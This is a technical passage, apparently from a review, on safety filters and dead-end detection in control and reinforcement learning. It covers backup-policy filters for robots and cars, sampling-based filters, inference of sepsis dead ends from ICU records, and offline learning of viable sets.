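2. It simulates the backup policy from x′ for M steps.
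3. It accepts a if every simulated state is allowed and the last one lies in Ω. Otherwise it applies the backup action π_b(x).

For the earlier braking car at 60 m and 20 m/s, the backup policy could be full braking and Ω could be standing still in front of the wall. If the controller proposes coasting, the simulated car brakes and stops just at the wall, so the filter accepts the proposal. If the controller proposes full acceleration, the simulated car brakes but still hits the wall, so the filter rejects the proposal and brakes at once.

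The shift-and-append proof from the pendulum example also applies here, with the backup policy supplying the appended action. The proof requires an accurate model and a starting state from which the backup policy works.

Let B be the set of states from which the backup policy passes the simulation. B is control-invariant, like the set used by the pendulum's filter, but a single simulation is enough to check whether a state belongs to it. This avoids the optimisation problem that a predictive safety filter solves when it searches for a new backup plan at each step.

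Commercial aviation regulators want the worst failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody knows how to show that a large neural network meets that standard. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if a filter guarantees safety whatever the controller proposes, engineers can verify the filter instead of the network, and they don't have to repeat the work each time someone retrains the network.

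### Three filters with one backup policy

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three methods that use a backup policy in different ways.

*Model predictive shielding* is closest to the procedure above. It simulates the controller for one update interval and the backup policy after that. If the simulated path passes, the controller keeps control until the next update; otherwise, the backup policy takes over completely.

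The safety filter *gatekeeper* also tries longer stretches under the controller. It simulates the controller for, say, ten seconds followed by the backup policy, then repeats this with progressively shorter stretches under the controller, and keeps the longest stretch that passes. The controller stays in charge if any stretch longer than zero passes.

A filter with a *backup control barrier function* corrects the controller's action instead of switching to the backup policy. It uses the backup policy only in simulation, running it from the current state and recording the margin at each point on the path. It then imposes a barrier condition like the car's on each margin and applies the action that meets all the conditions and is closest to the one the controller proposed.

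For the car, the smallest margin on a full-braking path is d − v²/10, the barrier function derived earlier. The simulation finds this value without a formula. But the filter applies its condition to every point on the path, including the car's present position, where the condition is v ≤ αd. Acceleration does not appear in this condition, so with α = 0.5, a car at 16 m and 10 m/s fails it whatever the car does, although it needs only 10 m to stop. Having a backup policy therefore does not make every decay rate workable.

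| | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper | Backup control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it simulates | The controller for one interval, then the backup | The controller for many possible durations, each followed by the backup | The backup from the current state |
| When it intervenes | When that one path fails | When every duration fails | When the proposal breaks a barrier condition |
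| How it intervenes | Switches to the backup | Switches to the backup | Applies the nearest action that meets the conditions |
| What it guarantees | A working backup at the next update | A working plan of controller first, backup later | The state stays in B, as long as the conditions have a solution |

All three guarantees assume an accurate model and a valid start. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the controller's action wherever model predictive shielding does, because the durations gatekeeper tests include the only one that shielding tests. Gatekeeper also accepts the action wherever the barrier filter would leave the controller's action unchanged in the current state and all nearby states in B.

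The extra durations matter when the backup manoeuvre temporarily stops working. In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, a robot had to travel along a hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and the only shelter on the way was a pocket in the side wall. The backup policy drove the robot to the pocket, or kept it at the goal once it had arrived.

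On part of the route between the pocket and the goal, the robot can't get back to the pocket in time but can reach the goal. Shielding and the barrier filter treated that part as a dead end. They sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and the robot never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle's first pass and then drove to the goal. The table gives averages over five runs.

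| | Time under the controller's own action | Reached the goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms |
| gatekeeper, durations tested in parallel | 87.5% | yes | 1.3 ms |

Gatekeeper's advantage depends on being able to simulate the controller. This is easy for a trained policy, but nobody can predict what an F-16 pilot will do more than a moment or so ahead, and a filter that relied on ten seconds of predicted piloting would fail if the pilot fainted. Once the hallway robot has passed the point where it could return to the pocket, its safety also depends on the controller behaving as the simulation predicted.

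### When another manoeuvre would have worked

Each of these filters still checks only one escape manoeuvre. Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s and can accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² forwards or backwards and, independently, sideways. It needs 4 m to stop. A flat obstacle stands 3 m ahead, and the robot has to move only 0.25 m sideways to clear it. A swerve would take one second and 2 m of forward travel, but a filter whose backup policy is braking would treat this state as a dead end. If the robot had to move 2.25 m sideways, the swerve would take 6 m of forward travel, and braking would be the better choice because it needs only 4 m.

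In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) give the filter a library of policies, such as stopping, changing lanes or flying off in each of 64 directions. The filter simulates them all in parallel and keeps those whose paths stay within the allowed states. It can recognise a state as safe if at least one policy in the library works from there.

The union of the states from which each manoeuvre works can still be smaller than the viability kernel, which contains every state from which the robot can stay safe. If an obstacle is 3.5 m ahead and the robot must move 1 m sideways to clear it, braking alone and swerving alone both fail because each takes 4 m. A robot that brakes and swerves at the same time moves 1 m sideways in two seconds while travelling only 3 m forwards, so it clears the obstacle.

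Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the library is large enough. Suppose some policy, not necessarily in the library, would take the robot along a path that stays at least 0.5 m from every obstacle. If a policy in the library always keeps the robot within 0.4 m of that path, it leaves at least 0.1 m of clearance and the filter will find it. Tighter gaps therefore require a denser library. The full theorem measures the difference between paths over the whole state, including speed, and allows for margins other than distance.

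Once several policies have passed, the filter has to choose one to build its barrier condition from. Kim and colleagues pick the policy whose condition leaves the largest range of actions open, then apply the permitted action closest to the proposed one. In simulation, they compared this rule with the obvious alternative, picking the policy whose condition requires the smallest change to the proposed action, and with filters that use one manoeuvre. The table shows the percentage of the 100 runs in each setting that failed.

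| Setting | Best filter with one manoeuvre | Library, smallest change | Library, widest range of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in hospital corridors | 86 | 99 | 14 |
| Car meeting black ice | 14 | 34 | 0 |
| Drone in a warehouse, simplified dynamics | 68 | 82 | 0 |
| Drone among 48 obstacles, full dynamics | 1 | 16 | 0 |

With the smallest-change rule, the library did worse than the best single manoeuvre in every setting. The researchers think this is because the rule keeps the robot on its course until too little time or space remains for any escape. Having more escapes to choose from helped only when the filter also acted early enough to use them.

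The warehouse runs show the effect of the library's size. With four directions, plus stopping and the normal controller, 8% of runs failed. With 64 directions, none did, and the computing time rose only from 13.5 to 23.4 ms per step because the simulations run in parallel. But a small library can also work well. With the full-dynamics drone, a filter with one well-chosen manoeuvre got through 99 of 100 runs.

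The hospital comparison is less even than it looks in the table. Stretchers came down the corridor faster than the robot could move and filled its whole width, so the only escape was into a room. The library contained policies for entering rooms, while the filters with one manoeuvre could only retrace the robot's route. The researchers also changed the conditions during each run by adding ice or obstacles that the original backup policies were not designed for. The older filters' failures therefore show how those filters behave when their theorems' assumptions no longer hold, and do not disprove the theorems.

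The library filter itself guarantees less than they do. Its policies need not end in a terminal safe set, so passing the test shows only that the simulated path stays within the allowed states for a few seconds. If no policy passes, the filter applies the one with the largest margin, with no guarantee of safety. Recursive feasibility is guaranteed only if every policy in the library is a true backup policy with a valid barrier condition and neither the system nor its surroundings change.

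*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) replaces the fixed policies with randomly drawn sequences of actions. The filter computes the state that the proposed action would produce and simulates several hundred sequences from there, each ending in a safe state such as standing still. If at least one sequence stays within the allowed states, the filter accepts the proposed action and stores the best sequence as its backup. Otherwise, it applies the first action of its stored backup.

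If the random search misses an escape manoeuvre, the filter intervenes unnecessarily. It remains safe because it still has a stored sequence that it has already checked.

Park and colleagues also limit how often the search can miss. For a tolerance ε and an error probability β, the filter draws at least

N = (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

sequences. If all of them fail, then with probability at least 1 − β a further draw would succeed with probability no more than ε. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 757. The reasoning is simple: if more than a tenth of all draws were safe, 757 failures in a row would be almost impossible. However, the bound concerns draws from the filter's own distribution. An escape that this distribution hardly ever produces can exist while the bound holds, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

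How the filter draws its samples matters more than how many it draws. One method concentrates them in a single bell-shaped cloud, and they tend to converge on one way round an obstacle. The method that Park and colleagues adapted keeps 12 candidate sequences, pulls each towards safety and pushes them apart, so some go left and others right. They tested both methods on a grid of starting positions among obstacles. With 757 samples, the filter intervened at 5,730 positions when it used the single cloud and at 4,672 when it used the spread-out candidates. Ten times as many samples reduced the second figure only to 4,549. In one run, the filter with the single cloud left the robot stuck short of its goal.

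The filter was also tested on a learned controller that steered several cars through an intersection without traffic lights. In 100 test cases with five cars, the controller alone caused 15 collisions. With the filter there were none, but it intervened in 38 cases, at least 23 of them unnecessarily. With three cars, it intervened in eight cases to prevent four collisions.

### When the map changes

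The ground is a convenient obstacle because it doesn't move and is already mapped. A robot in an unfamiliar building has only what its sensors have detected so far, and a backup manoeuvre that works on its current map may run into something that isn't on the map yet. Recursive feasibility then fails however far ahead the robot planned, because the old plan met all the constraints at the time and they have since changed.

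If the braking car's sensor has a range of 50 m and its filter treats unseen road as clear, the car can reach its top speed of 30 m/s on a road that appears empty. It needs 90 m to stop from that speed, so by the time a wall comes into range at 50 m, the car is already in a dead-end state, even though its map had shown no danger until then.

If the filter treats unseen road as a wall, the car must always be able to stop within the road it has seen. Holding speed v for one second, until the next sensor reading, uses up v metres, and braking then takes v²/10 metres more. The condition v + v²/10 ≤ 50 limits the car to about 17.9 m/s. Any real wall that comes into view is then at least as far away as the imaginary one, so the backup still works. The car has to drive more slowly to ensure this, and a shorter sensor range or weaker brakes would lower the limit further.

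This argument also assumes that the sensor is right about the space it reports as free, and that this space stays free. *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* states both assumptions. If they hold, the known free space can only grow, and a path that is safe now will stay safe.

That framework also covers vehicles that can't stop, such as fixed-wing aircraft. Every plan must either reach the goal or leave the vehicle able to return to its starting state, always through space already known to be free. A vehicle that returns can repeat the loop indefinitely, so it doesn't need a place to stop. The planner builds a graph by alternately finding new states that the vehicle can reach and checking which of them have a way back. The vehicle may travel only through states that pass this check, which keeps it out of passages too narrow to turn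 round in.

If the goal is reachable by exploring in this way, the planner eventually finds it with probability 1. The planner cannot reach a goal beyond a point of no return while the last part of the route is still unseen, even if the route is clear.

Methods that compute the viability kernel in advance also fail on new maps, because each map has its own kernel and solving for it takes too long while the robot is moving. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* trains neural networks to estimate the safety value from the robot's current view. The safety value can never exceed the present margin, so the network learns only how much to subtract from that margin, and its design ensures that this amount is never negative. The estimated safe set therefore can't include an obstacle that the robot has detected, even if the network makes errors, but it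 can include dead ends if the network subtracts too little.

When obstacles move, space that was seen to be free may not stay free, and standing still may not be safe. Suppose the car is travelling at 17.9 m/s and an oncoming vehicle appears 50 m away, moving at 15 m/s. The car needs 3.6 seconds and 32 m to stop, but the other vehicle reaches the car's stopping point in just over one second. If the filter assumes that an obstacle could always be approaching at 15 m/s from just beyond its view, then after 3.3 seconds no part of the visible road is certain to be free, so a plan that lasts longer than that has no safe set to end in.

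One way to restore the guarantee is to find a place that the moving obstacles can't enter, such as the pocket in the hallway. Another is to assume that the robot can predict their motion correctly, which makes the guarantee only as reliable as the prediction. The library filter uses predictions and guarantees safety only for the length of its simulation, 7.2 seconds in the hospital. Kim and colleagues say that passing the test on the current map does not guarantee a solution after the next sensor reading. Their robot could wait in the hospital rooms, but it still collided or ran out of permitted actions in 12 of the 100 runs.

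## Intensive-care records: inferring dead ends from patient outcomes

The robot in the hospital corridor could simulate an escape because its designers had equations for how it moves. Nobody has such equations for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors can't experiment on patients to find out when death becomes unavoidable. Researchers have instead tried to infer dead ends using only hospital records of what staff measured, which treatments they gave and who died.

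### Capping the probability of a risky action

The method grew out of work on reinforcement learning, where a program that explores at random may spend much of its training in situations where it can no longer succeed. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), gives the example of a robot learning to walk across a table. Once it steps off the edge, nothing it does matters, and it receives no signal until it lands.

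*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) calls a state a dead end if the bad outcome is certain to follow whatever the agent does. When chance is involved, this definition is narrower than the robust one, which counted S as a dead end in the five-state example because a slip was possible. Under the 2019 definition, a state is not a dead end even if its best available action fails 99% of the time.

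Their *security condition* limits how often a policy may choose an action that could lead to a dead end. Let π(s, a) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Let P_D(s, a) be the probability that the action leads to a dead end, and F_D(s, a) the probability that it leads straight to the bad outcome. For every λ between 0 and 1, the condition requires that

if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ.

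If an action has an 80% chance of ending in one of these two ways, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

This condition is weaker than a safety filter. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end and the only alternative is harmless. The policy may choose the risky action half the time, which gives it a 25% chance of entering a dead end at that step. That may be acceptable in a video game, where the program has to keep exploring. The condition can also be impossible to meet. If there are only two actions and each has a 60% chance of leading to a dead end, the policy may choose each at most 40% of the time, but the two probabilities must add to 100%.

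### A value function that counts only deaths

Computing P_D directly would require a list of the dead ends, which the researchers are trying to find. They instead learn a separate value function from rewards of −1 for a step into the bad outcome and 0 for every other step, without discounting later rewards. In the medical version, a run's total reward is −1 if it ends in death and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is minus the probability of death.

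Let Q_D(s, a) be the highest expected total that any later choices can achieve after treatment a in state s. Then −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. It has three parts, all for the same state and treatment:

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D.

The patient may enter a dead end, after which death is certain, or may die at once. M_D covers the remaining deaths, in which the patient reaches a state that is not a dead end but dies despite the best possible care. Since M_D cannot be negative, any policy that satisfies

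π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

also satisfies the security condition. For example, suppose a treatment kills 10% of patients at once and puts 30% in a dead end. The other 60% reach a state in which one patient in five dies even with the best care. Then M_D is 0.12 and −Q_D is 0.52, so the policy may choose the treatment at most 48% of the time. The security condition alone would have allowed 60%.

Because Q_D is undiscounted, it is exactly −1 for every treatment in a dead end, however long the patient survives. With a discount factor of 0.99, a dead end 50 steps before death would have a value of about −0.61. Discounting made a doomed car look safe in the same way when the wall was still far away.

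The highest attainable probability of survival is 1 + max Q_D, where the maximum is taken over all treatments. The elimination procedure can compute such probabilities when the model is known, and *Q-learning* can estimate them from recorded steps when it isn't. For each step, Q-learning moves its estimate for the treatment given towards the reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state.

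Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to hospital records in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They argue that an ordinary mortality predictor cannot replace Q_D, because the predictor estimates patients' risk of death under the care they usually receive, while Q_D is meant to estimate their risk under the best care. They also distinguish their method from earlier work by Irpan and colleagues, which classifies state-action pairs as feasible or catastrophic to rank policies. Fatemi and Killian's value function gives a probability and can be used to judge a single decision.

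They added a second value function, Q_R, which gives the highest attainable probability of recovery. Its reward is +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. A *rescue state* is one from which some sequence of treatments makes recovery certain. If every patient either dies or recovers, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, so with exact values the second function would be redundant. But they estimate the two functions with separate neural networks and use each to check the other for errors.

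The researchers first tested the method on Life-Gate, a small grid world in which an agent looks for an exit. In the dead-end region, whatever action the agent chooses, each step has a 70% chance of moving it towards a "death gate" and otherwise leaves it in place. The agent knows only its position. Even before training had fully converged, the learned values were −1 in almost all of the dead-end region, and a threshold of −0.7 separated most dead ends from other states. The researchers could check this because they had drawn the map.

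### From patient records to warning flags

The hospital data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died within 48 hours of their last recorded observation. They divided each stay into four-hour steps. The possible treatments were the 25 combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

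One set of readings describes a patient's state poorly because it does not show whether the patient is improving. A neural network summarised the 44 measurements at each step, together with the earlier readings and treatments, in 64 numbers. The researchers trained it to predict the next measurements from this summary and the current treatment. The networks for Q_D and Q_R received only the summary. All three networks learned from 75% of the patients, and the results below come from a separate 20%.

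In theory, some threshold separates the treatments that are certain to lead to death from all the others, but it may lie arbitrarily close to −1. The learned values were far too imprecise to use such a threshold, so the researchers chose thresholds based on the distribution of the values. They raised a red flag when Q_D was at most −0.25 and Q_R at most 0.75, and a yellow flag at the looser limits of −0.15 and 0.85. The published histograms behind this choice show the test patients, so the error rates may be somewhat too low.

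Taken literally, these red-flag limits correspond to a 25% risk of death, far from certainty. The estimates aren't calibrated probabilities, because the researchers showed the networks extra deaths during training and because such networks tend to overestimate values. The researchers also flagged patients' states by the median value of the 25 treatments instead of the highest, because the highest estimate often has the largest error. A state can therefore get a red flag even if 12 of the 25 treatments have estimates better than the threshold. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as exact mathematical dead ends.

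The table shows the percentage of patients whose state had each flag at times counted back from their last record. A patient with a red flag is not also counted as yellow.

| Hours before last record | Red, survived | Red, died | Yellow, survived | Yellow, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| 48 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 13.4 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 14.7 | 1.7 | 17.1 |
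| 8 | 0.2 | 17.8 | 1.5 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 22.0 | 1.5 | 17.6 |

Flags were far more common among patients who died, and they became more frequent towards the end. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag for roughly eight hours or more, compared with 0.5% of survivors. But four hours before the last record, about 60% of the patients who went on to die had no flag at all.

The researchers found that 89% of the patients who died had no flag during their first eight hours, and took this as a sign that these patients did not necessarily arrive beyond saving. But most of the patients who died also had no flag shortly before death, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a patient could still have been saved.

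The researchers also looked at what happened around the first flag in 77 survivors and 74 patients who died. Before the flag, the two groups had similar estimated values and similar organ-failure scores. The values dropped four to eight hours before the flag, at about the time doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Afterwards, the survivors' values recovered, while those of the patients who died collapsed. The treatments doctors gave had lower estimated values than the fifth-best of the 25 options. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have helped push some patients into dead ends.

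### Looking at the worst outcomes

Two years later, some of the same researchers published a more cautious version, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023). It estimates the whole distribution of outcomes after each treatment instead of only the average, then uses the *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. This is never higher than the overall average, so replacing Q_D with it can only tighten the cap on each treatment, and the security condition still holds.

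The gain in information is smaller than it sounds. Each patient's total is either −1 or 0, so the probability of death p determines the entire distribution. With exact estimates, the conditional value at risk would be

−min(1, p/α).

For α = 0.1, a 3% risk of death gives −0.3, while a 10% risk gives −1, the same value as a dead end. An exact version would therefore warn earlier but could not distinguish a patient with a 10% risk from one who was certain to die. Any improvement in telling patients apart has to come from better learning, because the exact distribution adds no information to the exact probability.

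The experiments fit this explanation. Killian and colleagues used a later version of the database, with hourly data on 6,188 patients, 836 of whom died. They measured how well each method separated patients who died from survivors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 2021 method scored 0.66 and the new one 0.79. The new method both estimates distributions and adds a training penalty that lowers the estimated values of treatments rarely seen in the data. Adding only the penalty to the 2021 method raised its score to 0.77, and so did estimating distributions without the penalty.

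Killian and colleagues report that their method flagged patients ten hours earlier on average. It also flagged survivors earlier by a similar amount, so the ten hours partly reflect flagging patients more readily in general. The method's higher separation score is better evidence because it accounts for false alarms.

### What happened and what would have happened

Nobody can observe a medical dead end directly. A patient's recovery shows that none of the earlier states was a dead end, but a patient who died might have survived with a different treatment. The studies can therefore count the survivors they wrongly flagged, but the share of deaths they flagged doesn't measure the share of dead ends they found.

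Doctors also choose treatments according to how ill the patient is, which causes a problem known as *confounding by severity*. Suppose two equally large groups of patients look the same in the records, but the doctors can see at the bedside that one group is sicker. At a low dose of a drug, 60% of the sicker group and 10% of the other group die. A high dose prevents a quarter of the deaths in each group, lowering the rates to 45% and 7.5%. The doctors give the high dose to 80% of the sicker group and 20% of the other.

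In the records, 37.5% of the patients on the high dose die, compared with 20% of those on the low dose. A method that learns from these records will rate the high dose as worse, and with a threshold of −0.25 it will flag only the high dose. If the doctors then gave everyone the low dose, the death rate would rise from about 29% to 35%. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

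Confounding could also produce the pattern around the first flag, since doctors increase doses when a patient deteriorates. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the two groups' similarity before the flag rules out inherent differences between survivors and the patients who died. But they aligned patients at the moment each one's estimated value first crossed the same threshold, which partly guarantees similar values before then. The similar organ-failure scores are better evidence, though they cover only what staff recorded. Fatemi and colleagues leave the causal link between treatment and outcome to further work, and Killian and colleagues say they make no causal claims.

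The 2021 paper also states that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died reduced their chances of survival. This figure is based on flags indicating that the estimated outlook after a treatment was poor. In a true dead end, every treatment has a poor outlook, so we can infer harm only by comparing the treatment with its alternatives, a comparison which confounding can bias.

Some treatment choices rarely appear in the data. If doctors almost never withhold vasopressors from patients with very low blood pressure, the networks have to extrapolate the outcome, and an overly optimistic estimate can hide a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the cap on treatments still works under certain pessimistic errors, but concede that neural networks may not meet the conditions of the proof. Too much pessimism is also a problem. If the estimate for every untried treatment started at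 −1 and stayed there, the method would treat those treatments as deadly because nobody had used them. The penalty in the 2023 version pushes estimates toward this error.

Even with perfect estimates, "whatever the treatment" would mean only whatever combination of the 25 doses. The method takes surgery, antibiotics and dialysis as given, as one hospital practised them at the time. A patient in such a dead end might survive with a newer drug or in another hospital. In the terms used earlier, this is a policy-relative dead end, though relative to a class of policies instead of a single one.

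Decisions to end treatment cause a further difficulty, because the records count a death as a bad outcome even if staff had disconnected life support or the patient had asked them to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues print notes on three patients who died, and in each case the family or staff had discussed or decided on comfort care. They cite such a discussion as confirmation that dead ends exist. The doctors may well have been right about these patients, but a death after the withdrawal of support cannot show that continued support would have failed. If a hospital used flags learned from such deaths to decide whom to stop treating, patients could die because they were flagged, and their deaths would appear to confirm the flags. Both papers warn against using the method on its own to deny patients treatment.

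Neither study tested whether acting on a flag saves lives. In 2021 Fatemi and colleagues had not tried their method on data from another hospital or asked clinicians to review the treatments it would avoid. Killian and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were beginning to apply theirs with clinicians. Even if doctors were using the flags, records alone could not show whether they save lives, because a patient who recovered after a doctor acted on a flag would look like a false alarm. A trial could show this by giving the flags to a random half of the medical teams and comparing how many patients died in each group.

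## Learning from logged data how many safe steps remain

In simulation, researchers can compare what a method learns from a fixed log of a car's past movements with the true viability kernel, a check they could not make for the dead ends they inferred from hospital records. Wang and Zhang did this for Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), which uses a log to learn the k-step viable sets K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on in order.

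### Why a single safety value is hard to learn

The more common approach is to learn one number per state, the safety value over an infinite horizon. The undiscounted equation for this value has many wrong solutions, as in the braking car example, so most learning methods discount the future. Wang and Zhang object that discounting can make the value of a distant failure smaller than a network's errors. With a discount factor of 0.95, a doomed state sixty steps before a crash has a value of about −0.05 if the crash itself counts as −1. A network with a typical error of 0.1 may well give that state a positive value, and a filter that checks only the sign will then accept it.

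A discount factor γ closer to 1 keeps the numbers larger but lets errors build up more. The method computes each state's estimate from the next state's estimate, so an error of e in every update can grow to e/(1 − γ), which is 20e for γ = 0.95 and 1,000e for γ = 0.999.

### One yes-or-no question per round

Each record in the log contains a state, the action taken there, the next state and whether the step broke a constraint. In round k, MoViL labels a record 1 if the step broke no constraint and the next state belongs to the learned version of Kₖ₋₁, and 0 otherwise. A new neural network then learns to predict the label from the state alone. This imitates the elimination procedure, which keeps a state of Kₖ₋₁ only if some action leads back into Kₖ₋₁. The labels are 0 or 1 in every round, so a distant failure counts as much as a near one.

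Under the conditions given earlier, the exact sets converge to the kernel. If a state belongs to every Kₖ, then for each k some actions lead from it into Kₖ, and the collection of these actions can only shrink as k grows. Because the collections are closed, bounded and never empty, at least one action belongs to all of them. That action leads to another state that belongs to every Kₖ, so the system can continue forever.

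Under the recursion, a state is viable if at least one action works, but the log contains only the actions that the logged controller took. If a fifth of the actions recorded around a state succeeded, the state is viable, yet an ordinary classifier would predict failure because most of them failed. MoViL therefore estimates the share of logged actions that succeed and counts the state as viable if this share is at least a threshold p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1.

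This threshold can exclude safe states. Suppose the braking car's log contains accelerations drawn evenly between −5 and +5 m/s². At the edge of the kernel only full braking works, so almost none of the logged actions succeed and the states there are dropped, which leaves fewer successful actions for states further back. Even with perfect estimates, the remaining set is the kernel of a car that can brake at only 4 m/s², which needs 50 m instead of 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. If full braking made up at least a tenth of the logged actions, the whole kernel would remain.

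### How one wrong label spreads

Each round builds on the one before, so an error can spread. In the five-state example, suppose the classifier wrongly deletes Q in the first round. P drops out in the second round, as it should, but S then has no remaining state to move to and drops out in the third. A filter built on the result would reject everything.

The dangerous error is the opposite one, in which the classifier keeps the dead end R in every round. P then always has an action that leads to a surviving state, so P stays too, and the filter accepts the fatal move from S to P.

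Wang and Zhang focus on wrong deletions because these are permanent, whereas a later round can still remove a state that an earlier one kept by mistake. If a logged run continued safely for at least k steps from a state, MoViL keeps that state in round k whatever the network predicts. When the dynamics are deterministic, this rule cannot keep a state by mistake, because the run proves that the state belongs to Kₖ. The rule covers only recorded states, and only for the number of steps recorded.

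For all other states, the guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. Let ε₊ be its largest overestimate of the success share and ε₋ its largest underestimate, over every state and round. Let C be a set of allowed states in which the logged controller stays, at each step, with probability at least α. If the dynamics are deterministic and

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then every learned set contains C and lies inside the true Kₖ. With p_min = 0.1 and errors of up to 0.04 either way, any region where the logged controller stays with probability at least 0.14 survives. A state with no successful action has a true share of zero, so its estimate cannot reach 0.1 and MoViL deletes it. Errors of this size therefore never accumulate.

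The condition applies to the worst state, however, so good average accuracy doesn't establish it. Logs also contain the least data where accuracy matters most, because a competent driver seldom comes close to the point of no return. If a log contains no failures, every label is 1 in the first round and in every later round, so MoViL would classify every state as viable.

The theorem also places only the limit of the learned sets inside the kernel. If the recursion stops after k rounds, even the true Kₖ still contains any dead end that lasts longer than k steps. MoViL stops when further rounds remove almost no states from a validation sample, so it could miss a long corridor of dead ends that few sampled states fall in.

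### A car that can only steer

Wang and Zhang measured the accuracy of the learned set on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed of 1 and can only steer. It must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.8 and makes a decision every 0.1 time units. The log contained 200,000 steps, with many starting points placed near the obstacle and some steering at its limits, so it had a larger share of dangerous situations than most real logs would.

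They compared MoViL with FISOR and FVI, two methods that learn a discounted value. FISOR used the same log as MoViL. FVI preserves the sign of the value in theory, but it needs the car's equations of motion. A separate grid calculation supplied the true kernel.

| Method | Overlap with true kernel | Non-viable states accepted | Viable states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
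| FVI | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL has the best overlap but the worst result in the second column of figures, which matters more for a safety filter. The difference between MoViL and FVI is small compared with the variation between the three training runs. FISOR accepted no non-viable states because it rejected many viable ones. The averages also include many easy states far from the obstacle, while a filter's hardest decisions are at the edge of the kernel.

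The overlap passed 99% after eight rounds and levelled off after about ten. A car heading straight for the centre of the obstacle must begin its tightest turn about 1.5 units away. If it starts slightly too late, it clips the obstacle about one time unit, or ten steps, later. No dead end here lasts much longer than that, so K₁₀ is almost exactly the kernel and further rounds change little.

### Acting on the learned set

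The second test covered 17 simulated tasks from a public benchmark. In eight, a robot runs along a corridor or round a track, and in the other nine, a car drives through traffic. A policy first learned to imitate the most successful fifth of the logged runs with low safety costs. For each action the policy proposed, two other networks estimated the probability that it would lead into the learned set. If the lower estimate was at least 0.99, the system carried out the action. Otherwise it chose the action with the lowest predicted future cost from ten similar candidates.

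That replacement does not have to pass the check. The cost prediction also assumes that the logged controller takes over afterwards. The procedure therefore lacks recursive feasibility, even if the learned set is perfect.

The table shows average returns (higher is better) and safety costs scaled so that the permitted cost is 1. BCQL and CPQ extend Q-learning with cost terms. CDT predicts actions from target returns and costs, and LSPC and GSCO use generative models to limit the policy to safer actions.

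| Method | Robots: return | Robots: cost | Driving: return | Driving: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| GSCO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| LSPC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| CDT | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| BCQL | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.64 | 4.37 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

Only MoViL and GSCO stayed within the limit on all 17 tasks, and MoViL had a higher average reward. However, MoViL did not meet Wang and Zhang's formal goal of zero violations. Its average cost rounded to zero on only five tasks.

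The viability check contributed to this result. On the robot tasks, the imitation policy alone had a higher return than the full method, but its cost came close to the limit. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost gave a lower return and a higher cost than the full method. On a task with a circling drone, tightening the threshold p_min from 0.005 to 0.2 lowered the cost. Raising it further to 0.3 increased the cost, possibly because the system rejected more good actions and relied more often on the unchecked replacement.

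### When every dead end fails within H steps

Ten rounds were enough for the steering car because it fails within a few steps of entering a dead end. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) assume that, for some number H, every dead end leads to failure within H steps, whatever the controller does. K_H then contains no dead ends, so it is the kernel. The braking car with a top speed of 30 m/s satisfies the assumption with H = 6.

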